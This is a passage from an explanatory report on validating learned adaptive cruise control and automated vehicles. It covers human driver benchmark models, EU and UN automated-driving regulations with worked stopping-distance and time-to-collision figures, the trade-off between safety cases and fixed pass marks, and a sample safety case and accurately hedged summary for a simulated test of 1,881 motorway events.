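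*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two driver models to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. If the model driver avoids the crash, the automated system is expected to avoid it too.

One of the models is simple enough to calculate by hand. The driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

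If the leader brakes at 7.6 m/s² from 60 km/h, the model driver needs a gap of about 24 m to avoid a collision, because it loses 1.15 s before braking and the equivalent of another 0.3 s while the braking builds up. The original text of the regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, requires a minimum following distance of 26.7 m at that speed, which is just enough. At 20 km/h, the minimum is 6.7 m, but the model driver would need 8 m. An automated system that keeps only the minimum distance at low speed therefore has to react faster than the model driver to avoid this crash.

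The reliability of such a benchmark depends on its driver model. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 cut-ins from American recordings in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. One model generally braked later than the real drivers did and crashed in three cases. An assessor who relied on that model would have excused an automated system for crashing in those three cases, even though the real drivers had avoided a crash.

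A tester could still make a replay test more informative by running the model driver through the same events and reporting how many collisions the model driver avoids that the learned controller doesn't. The tester would also no longer need to use the controller's own weak brakes to decide which collisions were avoidable.

### The numbers in the EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on a fixed route. Of these documents, it comes closest to setting a numerical risk target, with a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours.

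The figure appears only in a footnote, as an indicative value, and the footnote allows manufacturers to use other measures. The Commission derived it from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer could not realistically show by driving before launch that its vehicles meet the figure, because that would take 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles operating ten hours a day.

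The regulation is much firmer about specific situations. A fully automated vehicle has to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. For cut-ins, it has to avoid a collision whenever the TTC is above a threshold, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. For vehicles whose passengers are seated and belted, the published thresholds follow from

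TTC = Δv/(2 · 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2

where Δv is the closing speed in m/s and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. The vehicle has 0.1 s to start braking and another 0.3 s to reach full strength. The last column below repeats the calculation for a controller that can brake at only 3 m/s², like the one Zhu and colleagues trained.

| Closing speed | TTC threshold | Gap at the threshold | Gap needed at 3 m/s² |
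|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 13.7 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 50.5 m |

Kesting and colleagues' emergency cut-in, with a closing speed of 30 km/h and a gap of 10 m, is above the threshold, so a fully automated vehicle would have to avoid that collision. A controller limited to braking at 3 m/s² could not avoid it. The regulation doesn't apply to ordinary ACC, where the driver is supposed to step in, so the collision would not be a violation.

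In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules but left the footnote unchanged. It mainly added requirements for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, under which the car must avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or is already in its path. An absolute rule is more realistic in a car park, where a car travelling at 10 km/h can stop in about a metre once it brakes.

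### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

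Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will then count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

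The rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task. They don't apply to ACC, with or without lane centring, as long as a human driver is responsible. Manufacturers of automated systems have to provide four main things:

- a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and handling hazards, which auditors check
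- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
- monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform after they go on sale.

The benchmark is again a competent human driver, whose performance the system has to match or exceed.

Credible simulation would be the hardest requirement for a typical replay test to meet. The obvious check is to repeat some of the simulated events with a real car on a track and compare the smallest gaps. In the worked example, adding a Prius's delay and lag to the simulation turned a near miss into a collision. If a track test confirmed that difference, the developer would have to add the delay and lag to the simulation or restrict the claim to gentler braking.

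Draft guidance for the new rules also addresses coverage and sample size. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle regulations, the European Commission proposed judging coverage by the operating environment, the system's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and said that none of these is enough alone. By that reasoning, the 100% coverage that de Gelder and colleagues calculated for highD would be only part of the evidence, because it measures one kind of coverage.

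The guidance doesn't specify how many tests to run. For tests of how a system hands over or stops when it can't continue, the Commission proposed deleting a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Manufacturers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and that number of them.

### Audited processes or fixed pass marks

In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the new UN rules told the UN forum that the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The minutes are in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules don't prescribe a single performance figure.

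One fixed list of tests would suit neither a parking system nor a motorway system well, because they face different dangers. Developers can also tune a system to a published list, which is particularly easy with a learned controller because they can train it on the test scenarios. And a fixed list leaves out failures that nobody has thought of. Neither the ISO nor the Euro NCAP tests included the dangerous pattern that Zhao and colleagues found through accelerated testing.

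Fixed pass marks are easier for outsiders to check than safety cases. Anyone can see whether a car hit the target on a track, but judging a safety case takes expertise and access to the manufacturer's documents. For example, the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Other researchers therefore can't tell whether the review was thorough.

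Authorities may also differ in the quality of argument they accept. China has been preparing national rules based on the global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The two approaches also treat a single failure differently. In ISO 21448's example, one error before the end of the test distance means the system fails the test. For the UN rules, SAE proposed that a manufacturer should analyse the cause of any collision during testing, and show that it has dealt with the cause if the system played a role. This analysis is more informative than a pass or fail result, but it makes a collision easier to explain away.

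ACC is simple enough to have both a standard test and a safety case. The test would use a public set of hard-braking and cut-in events with a pass mark, which would make controllers comparable. It would also need some unpublished events, so that developers could not train on the whole test. The safety case would cover what the test leaves out.

### A safety case for 1,881 clean events

Suppose a company's learned ACC had no collisions in 1,881 replayed highD events, and the company wants to claim that the system is acceptably safe on motorways with an attentive driver. That claim depends on several smaller claims, and the replay test is evidence for only the first.

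| Smaller claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The controller avoids collisions when it has correct information | Replay tests, including hard braking and cut-ins |
| The car detects the leader in time | Track and road tests with real sensors |
| The car brakes as commanded | Brake tests with worn tyres, a full load and a wet road |
| The driver notices and corrects the remaining errors | Studies of drivers using this system |
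| The system stays safe after updates | Repeated tests and monitoring on the road |

The safety case for the first claim could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary motorway following, the controller collides in fewer than 0.16% of 15-second events |
| Context | One software version, with any safety override named; traffic like that at the six highD sites; one leader; no cut-ins |
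| Evidence | No collisions in 1,881 events that the developers used for neither training nor selection |
| Assumptions | Events are independent and represent the intended traffic; measurements are exact; the car responds instantly; the leader would have driven the same way |
| Gaps | Few or no emergency stops; no stationary vehicles, rain or sensor failures; no vehicle behind; unknown number of events that required braking |

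The assumptions are the weakest part. The events are not fully independent, so the true upper confidence bound is higher than 0.16%, and no real car has exact measurements or instant brakes. A reviewer should accept the claim only for the simulated car until track tests show how accurate the simulation is.

Some gaps are easier to close than others. Counting how many of the 1,881 events a constant-speed car gets through without a collision would take minutes and would show how many required a response. Adding a delay, a lag and dropouts in the leader's data is also easy. Measuring how often the real sensors lose a leader in heavy rain could take months.

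Even without the gaps, the claim would be modest. A rate of 0.16% per event equals one collision every 2.6 hours, which would be unacceptable in a car without a driver ready to brake. Meeting the invented validation target of 30,000 km would take about 90,000 events without late braking, 48 times as many as in this test.

### Wording that the evidence supports

"The controller is collision-free" is too strong, because it turns a count from one test into a property of the controller. "The controller is safe for motorway use" is worse, since it also covers the sensors, the brakes and the driver. "The controller had a collision rate of 0%" is accurate for the test but invites readers to apply it to the road. An accurate summary would be:

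> In simulation, this version of the controller had no collisions in 1,881 recorded motorway events of 15 seconds each, about 7.8 hours of driving. The simulated car had exact measurements and responded instantly. If the events are independent and representative, the collision rate in such a simulation is below 0.16% per event with 95% confidence. The test did not include cut-ins or stationary vehicles, and it does not give a collision rate for real roads.

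If a safety override was on during the test, the first sentence should use the phrase "the controller with its safety override". The summary should also give the number of events in which the constant-speed car collided, once the developers have counted them.
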